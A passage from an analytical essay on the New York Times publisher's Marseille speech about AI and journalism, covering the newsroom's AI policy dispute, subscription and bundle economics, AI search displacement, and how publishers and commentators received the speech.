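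The Guild has the better argument about the policy. Under the principles, editors must review what generative AI produces, and summaries that no editor read don't seem to comply. Management had asked staff to rely on those principles instead of a contract, so the test weakened management's position. But the Guild's demand for human oversight of all AI use would make the search tool impractical.

The Times has a system called Stet, for which editors wrote a detailed scoring guide. Software uses the guide to grade AI-generated copy, and editors review a random sample, Nguyen wrote. As a reasonable middle position, the paper could allow this kind of checking for labelled summaries of articles that editors have already approved, and require an editor to read everything else. Sampling would measure how often summaries were wrong, but readers would still see some of the wrong ones.

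The dispute continued into the autumn, and on 17 September Guild members protested over AI and health care costs outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala, as Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*. The two sides had not announced an agreement by early December. The union for the paper's technology staff has separately accused management of using AI to monitor their performance, according to Flood (2026) in *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*.

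Other publishers have put AI rules in contracts. Philadelphia Inquirer employees approved a three-year agreement that includes them (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*). The Seattle Times has agreed in talks that AI won't interview sources or write stories, but its union also wants guarantees for jobs such as copy editing and photography (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). Publishers can make narrow promises like these without knowing what next year's models will be able to do.

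Union contracts can also affect what readers learn about how a story was produced. McClatchy, a newspaper chain, uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories for different audiences. At the Sacramento Bee, which has AI provisions in its union contract, reporters withhold their bylines from these versions. At the chain's Centre Daily Times, which has no union, the versions credit the reporter and add "Produced with AI assistance", CJR found.

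### Whether AI saves money

Many journalists already use AI. In a Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 UK journalists in late 2024, 56% said they used it for work at least once a week. American non-profit newsrooms most often reported using AI for data analysis, grant applications and data collection, according to a 2025 survey cited by CJR.

There is less evidence that AI cuts costs. The Reuters Institute also asked media managers around the world about AI for its 2026 forecast, and 67% said it hadn't led them to cut any jobs so far, while 16% said they had slightly reduced staff. 44% called AI's results promising and 42% called them limited. Their answers predate this year's much more capable models, so the savings may be larger now. Job cuts are also an incomplete measure of savings, because a reporter who saves an hour may spend it on another story.

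About 300 people at the Times had tried Cheatsheet while it was in beta, but only 50 were very active users, according to a report quoted by Roblog. The Times says AI saves time on alt text, the image descriptions that software reads aloud to blind readers, but it hasn't published a figure. The case that AI improves investigations is stronger, because the Epstein and Grok stories would have been impractical without it. But the Times chose these successes for an awards entry, so they don't show how often its reporters use AI and find nothing.

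A smaller newsroom can measure how much time AI saves, provided it counts the time spent checking. Suppose a reporter takes five hours to transcribe a council meeting herself, but only 30 minutes to check the quotations she wants in an AI transcript. The AI saves her four and a half hours. If she takes 45 minutes to write a short news item and 40 to verify an AI draft, the AI saves only five minutes and adds a risk of error.

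### Buying from the companies it accuses

The Times uses AI from companies it is suing. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025) reported that the paper had approved products from OpenAI and Microsoft for staff use. Staff could use OpenAI's models only through its business service and with the legal department's approval, but those models had still been trained on the material at issue in the lawsuit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, Kopit Levien said the company had also given its product engineers Claude Code, a programming tool. Sulzberger criticised the tool's maker, Anthropic, in Marseille.

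Sulzberger's distinction between AI technology and the conduct of its makers is a good reply to anyone who thinks a critic of AI companies shouldn't use AI at all. It is a weaker reply to the objection that the Times buys AI products from companies whose conduct it condemns, because its money supports those companies. The Times also says they built their models by copying its articles, so it can't entirely separate the product from the conduct. Its original complaint against OpenAI asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporated Times work.

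The practical defence is better, because losing one newspaper as a customer would barely affect OpenAI, while the newspaper's reporters would lose useful tools. Switching suppliers wouldn't help much either, since the leading developers have all faced similar accusations about their training data. A publisher can reasonably buy these tools while suing their makers, but it should disclose this, and its contracts should forbid suppliers from training on its drafts and notes.

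The Times also copies other people's work with AI. Its "Manosphere Report" transcribes and summarises new episodes of dozens of podcasts, then emails the results to journalists. Willison (2026) quotes Zach Seward, who runs the paper's AI initiatives, saying the report gave "a really fast and clear signal" that part of Trump's base was unhappy with the administration. The Times uses the summaries to decide what to report and doesn't offer them to the public in place of the podcasts, so the copying is probably fair use. But OpenAI also says it copies whole works to extract facts. The Times can consistently object to copying that replaces the original, but it would struggle to defend the Manosphere Report if all unlicensed copying were theft.

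## Can direct readers, original reporting and public support protect publishers?

Of the last three recommendations, winning direct readers protects a publisher best, because the publisher can keep earning from them when Google or a chatbot stops sending visitors. Original reporting gives people a reason to come directly, but it doesn't protect a publisher much on its own, because a chatbot can repeat an exclusive within minutes. There is very little evidence that explaining why journalism matters persuades more people to pay for it.

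The Times is far ahead of most publishers in attracting direct readers. It had 13.76 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026). All but 540,000 were digital-only.

### How direct readers make money

Sulzberger wanted publishers to make their relationships with readers "loyal, habituated and valuable". At the Times, this usually happens in stages:

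1. Someone arrives through a search result, a social media post or a free game.
2. The Times asks them to register, which gives it a way to contact them, and lets them read a few articles free.
3. Newsletters and the app bring them back, ideally every day.
4. They subscribe, often at a promotional price.
5. The price goes up. In 2026 the Times moved some long-standing bundle subscribers from $25 to $30, according to PPC Land (2026).

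A subscriber is worth far more to a publisher than a single visit. The hypothetical regional publisher in the licensing example earned $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits and charged $100 a year for a subscription, so one subscriber brought in as much each year as 5,000 visits.

That publisher had 30,000 subscribers who stayed for three years on average, so about 10,000 left each year and it had to find 10,000 new ones to stay the same size. If it cut cancellations by a quarter, it would finish the year with 2,500 more subscribers, worth $250,000 a year, which is more than the licence fee the chatbot company offered. Alternatively, with those more loyal readers, it could lose a quarter of its new sign-ups without shrinking, so it would depend less on referrals.

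Direct readers, original reporting and public support don't end publishers' dependence on other companies' platforms, because publishers still need those platforms to reach people who don't yet subscribe. Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, told Stratechery that the company needs "many tens of millions of people who do not yet pay" to read, watch or play something regularly. To reach them, the Times still posts videos on TikTok and Instagram, where it has no real business model. Most people who use its app already subscribe, and most people who listen to its podcast The Daily do so on Apple or Spotify.

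AI agents could also come between a publisher and its subscribers. In November an investor asked whether subscribers might use agents to negotiate their price. Kopit Levien said the Times hadn't seen any effect yet and could block particular tools. But blocking a subscriber's agent would annoy the subscriber, so it may be harder than blocking a scraper.

### Do people subscribe for the news?

The Times sells a bundle of news, games, recipes, sports coverage from The Athletic, audio, and product reviews from Wirecutter. It also sells most of these separately. After Sulzberger's visit to Stanford, Colby Hall argued in Mediaite that many subscribers come for Cooking and Wordle and merely "tolerate the news". If he is right, the Times's success is weak evidence that people will pay for journalism.

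The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report* provides the best test because it divides digital subscribers into three groups. The revenue shares below are estimates based on the company's figures for the average number of subscribers and revenue per subscriber.

| What they pay for | Subscribers, end of 2025 | Revenue per subscriber every 28 days | Share of digital subscription revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
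| The bundle, or several products | 6.48 million | $12.67 | About 69% |
| News only | 1.47 million | $12.57 | About 19% |
| One product other than news | 4.27 million | $3.47 | About 12% |

Hall has a point about the number of subscribers. More than a third of the Times's subscribers paid only for a single product other than news. In the second half of 2025, after the Times started charging for its Mini crossword, this group's growth equalled three-quarters of the total increase in digital subscribers.

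His argument about money is weaker, because nearly 90% of digital subscription revenue came from people who paid for news, either alone or, more often, in a bundle. Readers who want only the puzzles can buy them for much less than the bundle. Digiday interviewed Nicole Cardoza, who cancelled her Times subscription in 2022 over the paper's coverage of transgender people but kept paying for Games, at $50 a year or $6 a month. The average bundle subscriber brought in about $165 a year at the 2025 rate.

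The figures don't show why people buy the bundle. The number of news-only subscribers fell from 1.93 million to 1.47 million during 2025, but many of these people probably switched because the bundle was a better offer, not because they had lost interest in news. The company's revenue per subscriber was almost identical for the two, and Andrey Mir, a media theorist quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), pointed out that readers will choose a bundle if news alone costs the same.

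How people spend their time supports Hall more. Subscribers now spend longer on games than on news, according to Aftermath, and some barely read the news. Jonathan Knight, who runs the games business, told the site that news is "lumpy" while games are a daily habit. He said bundle subscribers who use both are the most likely to stay. That may be partly because they were already keener.

Outsiders will find it harder to check any of this in future because the Times stopped publishing the three-way split after 2025. Subscription Insider's *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow* (2026) noted that the company also doesn't disclose how well each product retains subscribers. The total is only an approximate count of paying customers, because a family subscription counts as two subscribers and the company estimates the number covered by group contracts from their value.

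The New York Times's business is healthy. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* that digital subscription revenue rose 14.6% to $421.3 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 55% of the company's revenue, and it kept growing after the price increase, which is good evidence that subscribers value what they get. But this is evidence about the whole package, so a publisher that sells only news shouldn't expect the same results.

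### Could a local paper copy the bundle?

A local paper could not build the Times's bundle. In 2025 the Times spent $264 million on product development and $152 million on media to promote its subscriptions. The Athletic has more than 500 journalists, more than almost any regional paper employs in total. Cooking has 25,000 recipes, all tested by people. These costs make sense when a company can spread them over millions of subscribers.

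A publisher can build a smaller bundle that includes other companies' products. Mediahuis, the Belgian company that owns De Standaard, sells a subscription that combines journalism with e-books, masterclasses, a hiking and cycling app, and access to the New York Times. Subscribers who had activated it cancelled 26.5% less, according to The Audiencers' *The New York Times is becoming subscription infrastructure for other publishers*. That is close to the quarter in the invented example, so the gain could be worth more to a regional publisher than a licence fee.

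The real effect is probably smaller, because the most enthusiastic subscribers are the most likely to activate an extra. Mediahuis could measure this by offering the extras to a random half of its new subscribers and comparing cancellations. The Audiencers belongs to Poool, which sells paywall software, so it has an interest in promoting subscriptions to publishers.

Nine publishers outside the United States, including Le Monde, El País and The Irish Times, now sell bundles that include the New York Times. They get international reporting without paying to produce it. But some of their readers will get used to reading the Times and may go to it directly if the arrangement ends. A publisher that escapes its dependence on Google this way therefore comes to depend on a competitor, though less than it depended on Google.

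The Times is already a very large competitor. FIPP, a trade association for media companies, counted 53 million digital-only subscriptions across 206 titles, up 24.7%, and the Times's total at the end of 2025 would be about 23% of that count. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, only 18% of people in 20 mostly wealthy countries paid for any online news, and many of those who paid had only one subscription. A local paper is therefore often competing with the Times for a reader's only subscription.

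A small publisher doesn't need millions of subscribers if its costs are low. Former staff of the sports site Deadspin founded Defector in 2020 with about 20 people, who jointly own it. In its first year it earned about $3.2 million, roughly 95% of it from subscriptions. It later started a puzzle programme inspired by the Times, and Aftermath described the programme as a similar success.

Defector shows that a small site can support itself on payments from direct readers, but it drew on Deadspin's large national following, which a newspaper in a town of 50,000 people doesn't have. If 5% of residents paid $100 a year, the paper would have $250,000, enough for perhaps two or three journalists after other costs. It would still need advertising, events or donations.

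For a local paper, the most useful part of the Times's model is giving people a reason to come back every day. It can do that with subjects it already knows better than anyone else, such as school sports results, planning applications, restaurant openings and death notices. A morning newsletter that collects them costs little and gives the paper readers' email addresses. The newsletter won't have the appeal of Wordle, but it would be hard for a chatbot to produce without the paper.

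### What AI answers replace most easily

AI answers take the most readers from articles that answer a question. In the Pew study of Google searches, 60% of searches beginning with words such as "who" or "why" produced an AI summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. A summary may be all a reader needs to learn how long to roast a chicken, but someone who searches for a newspaper by name wants to visit it.

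Publishers' traffic shows a similar difference. Digital Content Next, an American trade association, collected data from 19 member companies for eight weeks in May and June 2025. Google referrals fell by a median of 7% from a year earlier for news brands and 14% for other brands. The sample is small and the data predate many changes to Google, but they fit the Medill researchers' view that AI in search had already hurt product reviews and evergreen articles.

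AI is reducing Wirecutter's search traffic, Owen noted, and the site is trying to rely less on affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when a reader buys something through its links. That revenue still rose in the third quarter of 2026, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean less money. People who arrive directly, or who search for Wirecutter by name, may be more likely to buy.

Recipes are exposed to AI competition too. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, told Kopit Levien that he gets recipes from ChatGPT. She replied that the Times's recipes are better because professional cooks test them. She may well be right, but people may still choose a free recipe if it is good enough, and she didn't say whether NYT Cooking had lost any traffic.

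Games are much safer from AI. An AI system can make a word puzzle in seconds, but people like Wordle partly because everyone gets the same one each day. Kopit Levien said a friend of her son's played four imitations after finishing Wordle, and argued that none had caught on because they weren't a shared experience. The bundle therefore combines some of the content most exposed to AI with some of the least exposed, which gives the Times protection that a publisher specialising in reviews or recipes doesn't have.

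There is less evidence about different kinds of news. A sentence can easily replace a report of a score or a vote. An investigation is harder to replace because readers may want to see the documents, and a column depends on who wrote it. The Audiencers advised publishers at the Marseille congress to track the share of their work that AI can't easily copy or summarise. That is sensible, but publishers have to judge each article themselves and will be tempted to overrate their own work. They could start with the pages that have lost the most search traffic since 2024.

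News executives already agree with Sulzberger about what to produce. In the Reuters Institute's survey for its 2026 forecast, far more of them planned to increase original investigations and on-the-ground reporting than to reduce them, and they planned to cut back on general news and service journalism. The survey covers only their plans, so it doesn't show whether investigations and on-the-ground reporting keep readers.

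### What happens to an exclusive

Suppose the regional paper spends $50,000 discovering that a mayor gave a contract to her brother's company. It publishes the story at 6:00 a.m., and by 6:10 a rival has rewritten it. A chatbot that fetches the rewrite can then tell anyone who asks what the mayor did. The rival can legally rewrite the story, and a paywall doesn't prevent this because the rival's reporter can buy a subscription.

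The paper can recover its money with 167 new subscribers who each pay $100 a year for three years, which is possible for a paper that has 30,000. If it instead charged AI systems Exa's pay-per-use price of $1 per 1,000 pages, they would have to fetch the story 50 million times. At current prices, almost all the money has to come from direct readers.

Those readers could get the news about the mayor from the chatbot an hour later, but they are paying partly because they expect the paper to find the next story. The best argument for Sulzberger's advice is that a chatbot can easily copy an exclusive, but only after it is published, so a newsroom that regularly breaks stories gives people a reason to check it first.

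A local paper has an advantage because it often has no rival to rewrite its work. If only one reporter attends the council meeting and the paper's server sends the article only to people who have paid, a chatbot may have nothing to summarise. But fewer people then learn what the council did, and the paper has fewer chances to attract new subscribers. It could reasonably make a short version free and keep the documents and detailed reporting for subscribers.

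Evidence that distinctive reporting keeps its audience is mixed. The Audiencers reported that Al Jazeera and Substack were the rare exceptions in a chart of falling traffic at the Marseille congress. Al Jazeera has reporters across the Middle East, which supports Sulzberger's argument, but the conflict in the Strait of Hormuz also greatly increased demand for news from the region this year. Substack hosts a lot of commentary as well as reporting, and its writers mostly reach readers by email, which suggests that a direct relationship may matter more than the amount of original reporting.

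The Washington Post shows that strong reporting doesn't always protect a publisher. It has one of the best records of investigative reporting in the United States, yet it cut about a third of its journalists in early 2026. UTS contrasted it with the Times. The Post had also alienated many of its subscribers. NPR reported that more than 250,000 cancelled within days in October 2024, after the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate. The editors behind its important stories had no control over that decision, and the stories didn't prevent the cancellations.

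Original reporting also benefits people who never pay for it. If the city cancels the mayor's contract and saves $2 million, every taxpayer gains, but only subscribers contributed to the $50,000. A publisher can do valuable work and still lose money, so Sulzberger's final recommendation concerns the public as well as readers.

### Where people get news and what they trust

NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) says the survey came out on 16 June, two weeks after the Marseille speech, and drew on almost 100,000 interviews in 48 markets. The survey found that audiences were becoming more fragmented as people turned to social and video platforms, individual creators and AI chatbots for news.

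This makes it harder for the Times to get readers into the habit of coming to it directly. In the 2023 edition, 22% of people said they got online news mainly by going directly to a news site or app, down from 32% in 2018. In the 2025 edition, social and video networks overtook both television and news sites as a source of news in the United States.

Chatbots are still a minority source of news. According to The Decoder, 17% of people aged 18 to 24 use them for news every week. That is a modest increase from 15% in the previous year's report, which put the figure for adults of all ages at 7%. Many more people see AI summaries on Google without thinking of them as a chatbot.

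The Decoder also listed what people use news chatbots for:

- asking follow-up questions, 42%
- getting current news, 35%
- summarising news, 34%
- checking whether a news source is reliable, 33%
- making news simpler, 30%

Publishers could offer the most popular of these themselves. Currently, a reader who finishes an article about interest rates has to leave the site to ask what happens to her mortgage. A tool that answered from the publisher's archive would keep her on the site, although it would need the same checks as any other AI product that readers see.

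The figure for checking reliability complicates Sulzberger's claim that when people want to check something that might be false, "a news source I trust" is their first choice and an AI chatbot comes last. He was describing the 2025 report, because the 2026 one hadn't come out, and he had the order right, with about 38% choosing a trusted news source and 9% a chatbot.

But 38% is less than half, and people could pick more than one answer. They were also saying what they would do, which may differ from what they do when a strange claim appears on their phone. In the newer survey, chatbots were especially popular for checking sources in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and where few people trust the news, such as Hungary and Romania. News organisations can be the "reliable alternative" Sulzberger described only where people trust them.

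Sulzberger cited Pew's finding that two-thirds of Americans are highly concerned about AI and misinformation. In the survey, published in April 2025, the figure was 66% for the public and 70% for AI experts. Another Pew survey that year found that only 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and that 75% never did.

This concern may not turn into demand for publishers' own work. People can distrust chatbots and newspapers equally, and those who trust a newspaper may not pay for one. Most Americans already agree with the message Sulzberger wants publishers to spread, but few pay for local news. In a 2024 Pew survey, 85% said local news outlets were at least somewhat important to their community, while only 15% had paid for local news in the past year.

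Some of them may not realise there is a problem. In the same survey, 63% thought their local news outlets were doing well financially. A local paper that is losing money may therefore gain more support by publishing its financial accounts than by running another editorial about democracy.

### Do public campaigns work?

Publishers run many campaigns but rarely measure their effects well. In February 2017, shortly after Donald Trump took office, the Times broadcast an advertisement called "The Truth Is Hard" during the Oscars. The Times added 308,000 digital news subscriptions that quarter, a record at the time. But it had added 276,000 in the quarter before the advertisement, when the election was driving people to the news. The campaign may have helped, but it's impossible to tell from those figures how much.

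A field experiment gives a clearer and more discouraging result. The political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton offered more than 2,500 people in Pennsylvania a free online subscription to a large newspaper in their region, and fewer than 2% accepted. Price wasn't why the others declined, and a campaign asking them to pay would presumably have done worse. Such a campaign might do better with people who already read the paper but haven't subscribed.

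Campaigns aimed at lawmakers may have a better chance, because they need to persuade far fewer people. British newspapers ran a front-page campaign on AI and copyright before the government retreated from its plan, although others also opposed the plan. Sulzberger's advice combines the goals of changing the law and gaining subscribers, but they need different campaigns.

Telling readers that AI companies are harming journalism also creates a conflict of interest, because a newspaper may be suing those companies or selling to them. It should disclose this each time. Not covering the issue isn't much better. The Times did not report on Sulzberger's speech, which left most of its readers to learn of his argument elsewhere.

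Showing readers how journalists work may persuade them more than telling them that the work matters. The Times has greatly increased the number of videos in which a reporter describes a story on camera, sometimes from near a war zone. Kopit Levien believes people will trust the paper more as they see more of the reporting process. She offered no measurements of trust, but the videos also bring in viewers, which benefits the Times whether or not trust increases.

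A local paper can test this cheaply by randomly splitting a newsletter list of 20,000 non-subscribers in half. One half would get an ordinary subscription offer, and the other would get the same offer with a short account of how a reporter uncovered the mayor's contract, what the work cost and what the city did afterwards. If 40 people subscribed in the first group and 60 in the second, that would be borderline evidence that the account worked, and the paper could repeat the test with its next investigation.

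## How did publishers and press commentators receive the speech?

Most of the publishers and press commentators who responded publicly liked the speech, but they said much more about its accusation against AI companies than about its eight recommendations. Branko Brkic, one of its warmest admirers, thought it still needed a plan. No AI company appears to have replied, and nobody seems to have published a hostile column.

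### In the hall

AFP reported loud applause, and delegates who wrote about the speech afterwards were impressed. Twipe described an audience "nailed to their seats" and a shared feeling that the industry would fight. The Audiencers called the speech the congress's "hardest line" and thought its best passage was about AI companies paying for everything except data. They also noticed that Sulzberger ended with the half people forget of a famous remark by the American writer Stewart Brand, who said that information wants to be free, but also that it wants to be expensive because it is so valuable.

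Not everyone in the audience looked pleased. Brkic, a former editor-in-chief of South Africa's Daily Maverick, wrote in The Nerve that he tried to count the "stony faces" of media executives aligned with technology companies and gave up. He didn't name any of them or say what they thought, so his account is weak evidence of disagreement. But many publishers in the room had deals with the companies Sulzberger was attacking, and applauding him didn't commit them to doing anything.

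Ladina Heimgartner, the president of WAN-IFRA, made a similar argument in her own speech at the opening ceremony. According to The Media Leader, she said the system could not work if the people who pay to produce facts are "the only ones not paid when machines sell them". She shared Sulzberger's complaint, but her remarks do not show that she endorsed his advice.

Her tone was harder than at the previous congress, in Kraków. In a May 2025 press release (EBU, 2025), she asked organisations that value facts to "come together at one table" and said that "we can make this work". The five steps for technology companies announced in the release already covered consent and fairness, so her demands had probably changed less than her tone.

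WAN-IFRA may not do much of the campaigning that Sulzberger wanted. Before the congress, Heimgartner told The Media Leader that WAN-IFRA did not see itself as a traditional lobbying body. The organization did form a partnership with SPUR in Marseille, according to its *New Innovation in Media Report unveiled in Marseille* (2026), though the two had presumably discussed it before Sulzberger spoke.

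The politicians at the ceremony were more cautious. Catherine Pégard, France's culture minister, said that dialogue respecting copyright "will always be preferable to litigation", a contrast with Sulzberger, who has spent $20 million on lawsuits. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said it was considering whether copyright owners needed more help to license their work to AI companies. She also announced Agora-EU, a programme with an estimated €3.2 billion for news media, which the Commission hopes to start in January 2028. That money could help newsrooms, but it wouldn't give them any of the legal rights on Sulzberger's list.

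### What readers learned about the recommendations

The Reuters Institute and Nieman Lab, Harvard's journalism site, republished the full text of Sulzberger's speech. Steve Brodner, a political cartoonist, reposted it in his newsletter under the approving title *The Speech We Have Needed*.

Eduardo Suárez, the Reuters Institute's editorial director, was more measured. He said in his newsletter that the speech was "even more remarkable" because publishers had signed far more deals with AI companies than they had filed lawsuits. He didn't say whether other publishers should adopt Sulzberger's unusual position.

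James Evelegh of the British trade magazine InPublishing called the speech "excellent" and got the Times's permission to print it in the July/August issue. His column is mostly 15 quotations from Sulzberger. Nearly all describe the problem, and Evelegh didn't discuss whether the recommendations would work.

Most publishers probably learned of the speech from a news report or a column, and these varied greatly in how much of the advice they included.

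| Account | Recommendations included |
| --- | --- |
| AFP's report in The Jakarta Post | None |
| InPublishing's column on Sulzberger | Standing up for rights, plus a line about distinctive journalism |
| The Media Leader | The four on defending publishers' work |
| Tobitt in Press Gazette | Seven in some detail |
| The Audiencers | All eight, in a few words each |

Press Gazette was the most useful of these to a publisher. It put the "tsunami" in its headline and the $20 million in the line below, but gave nearly half the article to the practical steps. It set out each step separately except being a destination first, which came up only in a quotation about original reporting.

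AFP's report described Sulzberger's anger but not what he wanted anyone to do. That is normal for a short news story, since an accusation of theft is more newsworthy than advice to write an AI policy. As a result, the four recommendations on resilience reached fewer people than the attack on AI companies, even though a small publisher can start on them without a lawyer.

GXpress' *Power without responsibility* (2026) also opened with the confrontation, citing Sulzberger's prediction that critics would portray him as part of an "ossified institution". In *Same Diagnosis, Seven Different Cures* (2026), John Rahim, writing for the publishing software company Purple, put the alleged theft first among his seven lessons from the congress. Rahim reported that the speakers he heard agreed about what was wrong but differed about what to do.

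Twipe's account agreed with Sulzberger that original reporting is valuable and that publishers should stop giving it away. But it also cited another speaker, Ezra Eeman, who said that less than 10% of ChatGPT queries are about news, and it concluded that chatbots are not replacing news brands. That conclusion is much more reassuring than anything Sulzberger said. Eeman's figure doesn't settle whether chatbots are replacing news brands, since a small share of ChatGPT's queries can still be a very large number, and it leaves out people who read AI summaries on Google.

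Twipe was also more hopeful about how publishers could use AI. It praised the German weekly Die Zeit for using AI to open up previously inaccessible Nazi archives, which brought in many new subscriptions. Sulzberger would probably have approved, because he recommended this kind of original reporting.

Twipe reversed one of Sulzberger's lines, quoting him as saying that AI is "not often wrong" but "often confidently wrong". Evelegh quoted him as saying that AI is "often not just wrong, but confidently wrong", which fits the speech's argument better.

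Some of this early coverage came from people with a stake in the event. Henriksson works for WAN-IFRA, The Media Leader's French edition was a media partner, and Twipe and Purple sell software to publishers. Their accounts are useful records of what people said and did in Marseille, but weaker evidence of how the wider industry felt.

### Brkic wants a plan

Brkic wrote the most enthusiastic of the longer responses, and also the most demanding. He now runs Project Kontinuum, a network that tries to help independent journalism survive, and had attended many similar conferences. Sulzberger's speech was the first that left him feeling "a real war is coming and that we actually stand a chance".

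In Brkic's telling, the Times first tried quiet diplomacy with OpenAI, but the company became more dismissive as its chief executive, Sam Altman, became more famous. The Times then sued, but two and a half years later it had no precedent that other publishers could use. In his view, many of them could close before a favourable ruling if they had to wait another 30 months. He therefore welcomed Sulzberger's decision to widen the dispute from OpenAI to the whole technology industry.

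The change was smaller than he made it sound, because the Times was already suing Microsoft and Perplexity too. But his point about time is a serious objection to Sulzberger's first recommendation. The Times can afford to wait for an appeal, while a small publisher could follow the advice and run out of money before the courts decide.

Brkic blamed publishers as well as technology companies. He thought the leaders of large news organisations had been content as long as they could "take a few cents off Big Tech's table", and had failed to notice that the whole industry was losing. To show how unequal the two sides are, he said Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns as much in three days as the Times does in a year.

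His argument was weaker when he said that Section 230, the website liability law, had let judges protect the "thieves". The law expressly exempts intellectual property claims, so it doesn't stop a publisher from suing over copied articles.

Brkic also thought the speech might mark the moment when Sulzberger and his peers "gave up on working with Big Tech", and he called their earlier hopes of coexistence a "fool's bargain". But Sulzberger advised publishers to license carefully and use AI aggressively, as the Times was already doing, rather than break off all dealings with technology companies.

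Brkic's main criticism concerned smaller newsrooms. He expected the biggest brands to survive, but in "serious and dangerous isolation" as the smaller newsrooms around them disappeared. He was pleased that Sulzberger had acknowledged these closures and called for a united response. But he thought that to succeed, Sulzberger would have to talk about the whole of the news media and offer a plan that thousands of struggling newsrooms could join. If nothing followed, he thought, Marseille would be remembered only for "a very good speech".

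This criticism is fair, because most of Sulzberger's eight recommendations are steps for each publisher to take alone. Brkic didn't say what the plan should contain or who would pay for it, which are the hard parts. The Times has since joined SPUR, but SPUR's standards won't keep a failing newsroom open.

### Did newsrooms ignore the speech?

Mark Hertsgaard, The Nation's environment correspondent, was surprised by how little attention the speech got. In his 18 June column, *Why Aren’t Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?* (Hertsgaard, 2026), he called it "unabashedly crusading", a stance he said Times publishers had rarely taken in 175 years. The speech named villains, involved enormous sums of money and had an audience with a commercial interest in the cause. He praised Le Monde, Variety and Press Gazette for reporting on it and The Seattle Times for printing excerpts, and asked why they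 were exceptions.

The New Republic ran the same column through Covering Climate Now, a journalism collaboration that Hertsgaard directs. The column is one person's opinion, so its appearance in two magazines doesn't show that two newsrooms independently reached the same conclusion.

The Times's business side issued the text of the speech as a press release, but Hertsgaard found no mention of the speech in the paper's news, business or opinion pages. He attributed this to an old newsroom habit of almost never reporting on one's own organisation, and thought a similar reluctance to report on competitors probably explained the lack of coverage elsewhere.

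That explanation is only partly convincing. The Times did report its own lawsuit against OpenAI, but a lawsuit is a public event with an opponent who can respond, while a speech by the paper's publisher is much closer to company promotion. Hertsgaard thought publishers' commercial interest in the speech should have led to more coverage, but a careful editor might see that interest as a reason to cover it less.

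He also underestimated the coverage, particularly outside the United States. AFP's report had appeared in Indonesia by the time he wrote, and it also ran in Bangladesh, as The Daily Star's *THEFT FROM NEWS*, and in Uganda, in New Vision. Even Le Monde's story, which he singled out for praise, came partly from AFP. Feedbagel, an aggregator, lists the byline as "Le Monde with AFP" in its summary, *NYT publisher A.G. Sulzberger accuses AI companies of intellectual property theft*.

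Some newspapers produced their own coverage. The Barcelona daily Ara reported the speech soon after Sulzberger gave it (*The editor of the 'New York Times' warns of the hijacking*). In Argentina, La Nación published an analysis from Marseille on 7 June, *Mensaje a la IA*, in which Saguier (2026) joked that news editors now shared a worry with Pope Leo XIV, who had just devoted his first encyclical to AI.

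The speech kept spreading after Hertsgaard's column. Le Grand Continent, a French journal, had published it in French on 1 June, and the Moroccan site Alkhabar analysed that version on 20 June in *قراءة في خطاب لو غراند كونتينان عن الذكاء الاصطناعي والصحافة* (2026). On 25 June another Argentine outlet, Perfil, used the speech's title in Spanish for a piece in its opinion section, *Inteligencia artificial, periodismo y el futuro incierto del espacio público* (2026). In July the regional Argentine paper La Arena quoted Sulzberger in *Robo descarado de propiedad intelectual. Es un tsunami* (2026), crediting both Le Figaro, which had published the original report, and another local paper that had already picked it up.

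Hertsgaard was therefore wrong to say that the rest of the media had been silent. But several newspapers had simply run the same agency story, which left out all of Sulzberger's advice. Hertsgaard's complaint holds up better if limited to large American newsrooms, where he found few reports, and to original coverage that examined what Sulzberger was asking publishers to do.

The complaint is also relevant to Sulzberger's eighth recommendation, to explain why journalism matters. If newsrooms won't report a prominent speech making that case, publishers will have to make it mainly through editorials and advertising, which readers have more reason to doubt.

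Hertsgaard accepted Sulzberger's analysis and urged other journalists to answer Sulzberger's call to work together, including through lawsuits. He didn't discuss licensing, legislation or how newsrooms should use AI. His own interest was climate reporting. He argued that AI harms the climate through the water and electricity its data centres use and by taking revenue from newsrooms that would otherwise cover the subject.

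He went further than Sulzberger by writing that AI companies' "theft" was one reason the United States had lost 75% of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers over two decades, citing Sulzberger for the numbers. But *A.I., Journalism and the Uncertain Future of the Public Square* (Sulzberger, 2026), the text published by the Times Company, dates the start of the AI era to "less than four years ago". AI can therefore have contributed only to the most recent losses, and readers who know that may distrust the rest of the argument.

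Brkic and Hertsgaard both wrote that Sulzberger had cast the companies as criminals. That reading is understandable because he spoke of theft, but the Times is suing for copyright infringement in civil court, where the dispute is about permission and damages. Publishers who repeat the accusation should limit it to copyright infringement, because a judge may still rule that some of the copying was lawful.

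### The doubters

Among publishers, Le Monde's Louis Dreyfus came closest to dissenting publicly. He had already questioned the value of joining SPUR, and in November he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AI was an "easy scapegoat" for publishers with low readership, according to The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026). His remark contradicts much of the diagnosis in Sulzberger's speech, though he wasn't responding to it.

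Dreyfus has a point, because newspapers were losing readers long before ChatGPT, and some of Sulzberger's figures obscured that earlier decline. But he has as much reason to defend Le Monde's deals with AI companies as Sulzberger has to defend his lawsuits.

Dreyfus also said that ChatGPT had boosted Le Monde's subscriber numbers 13 times more than Google searches had. This figure probably compares the rates at which visitors subscribe, not the total subscribers from each source. Twipe reported similar comparisons of rates from Marseille, where delegates heard that readers who reached Le Monde through AI products subscribed at 17 times the rate of those who came from Facebook.

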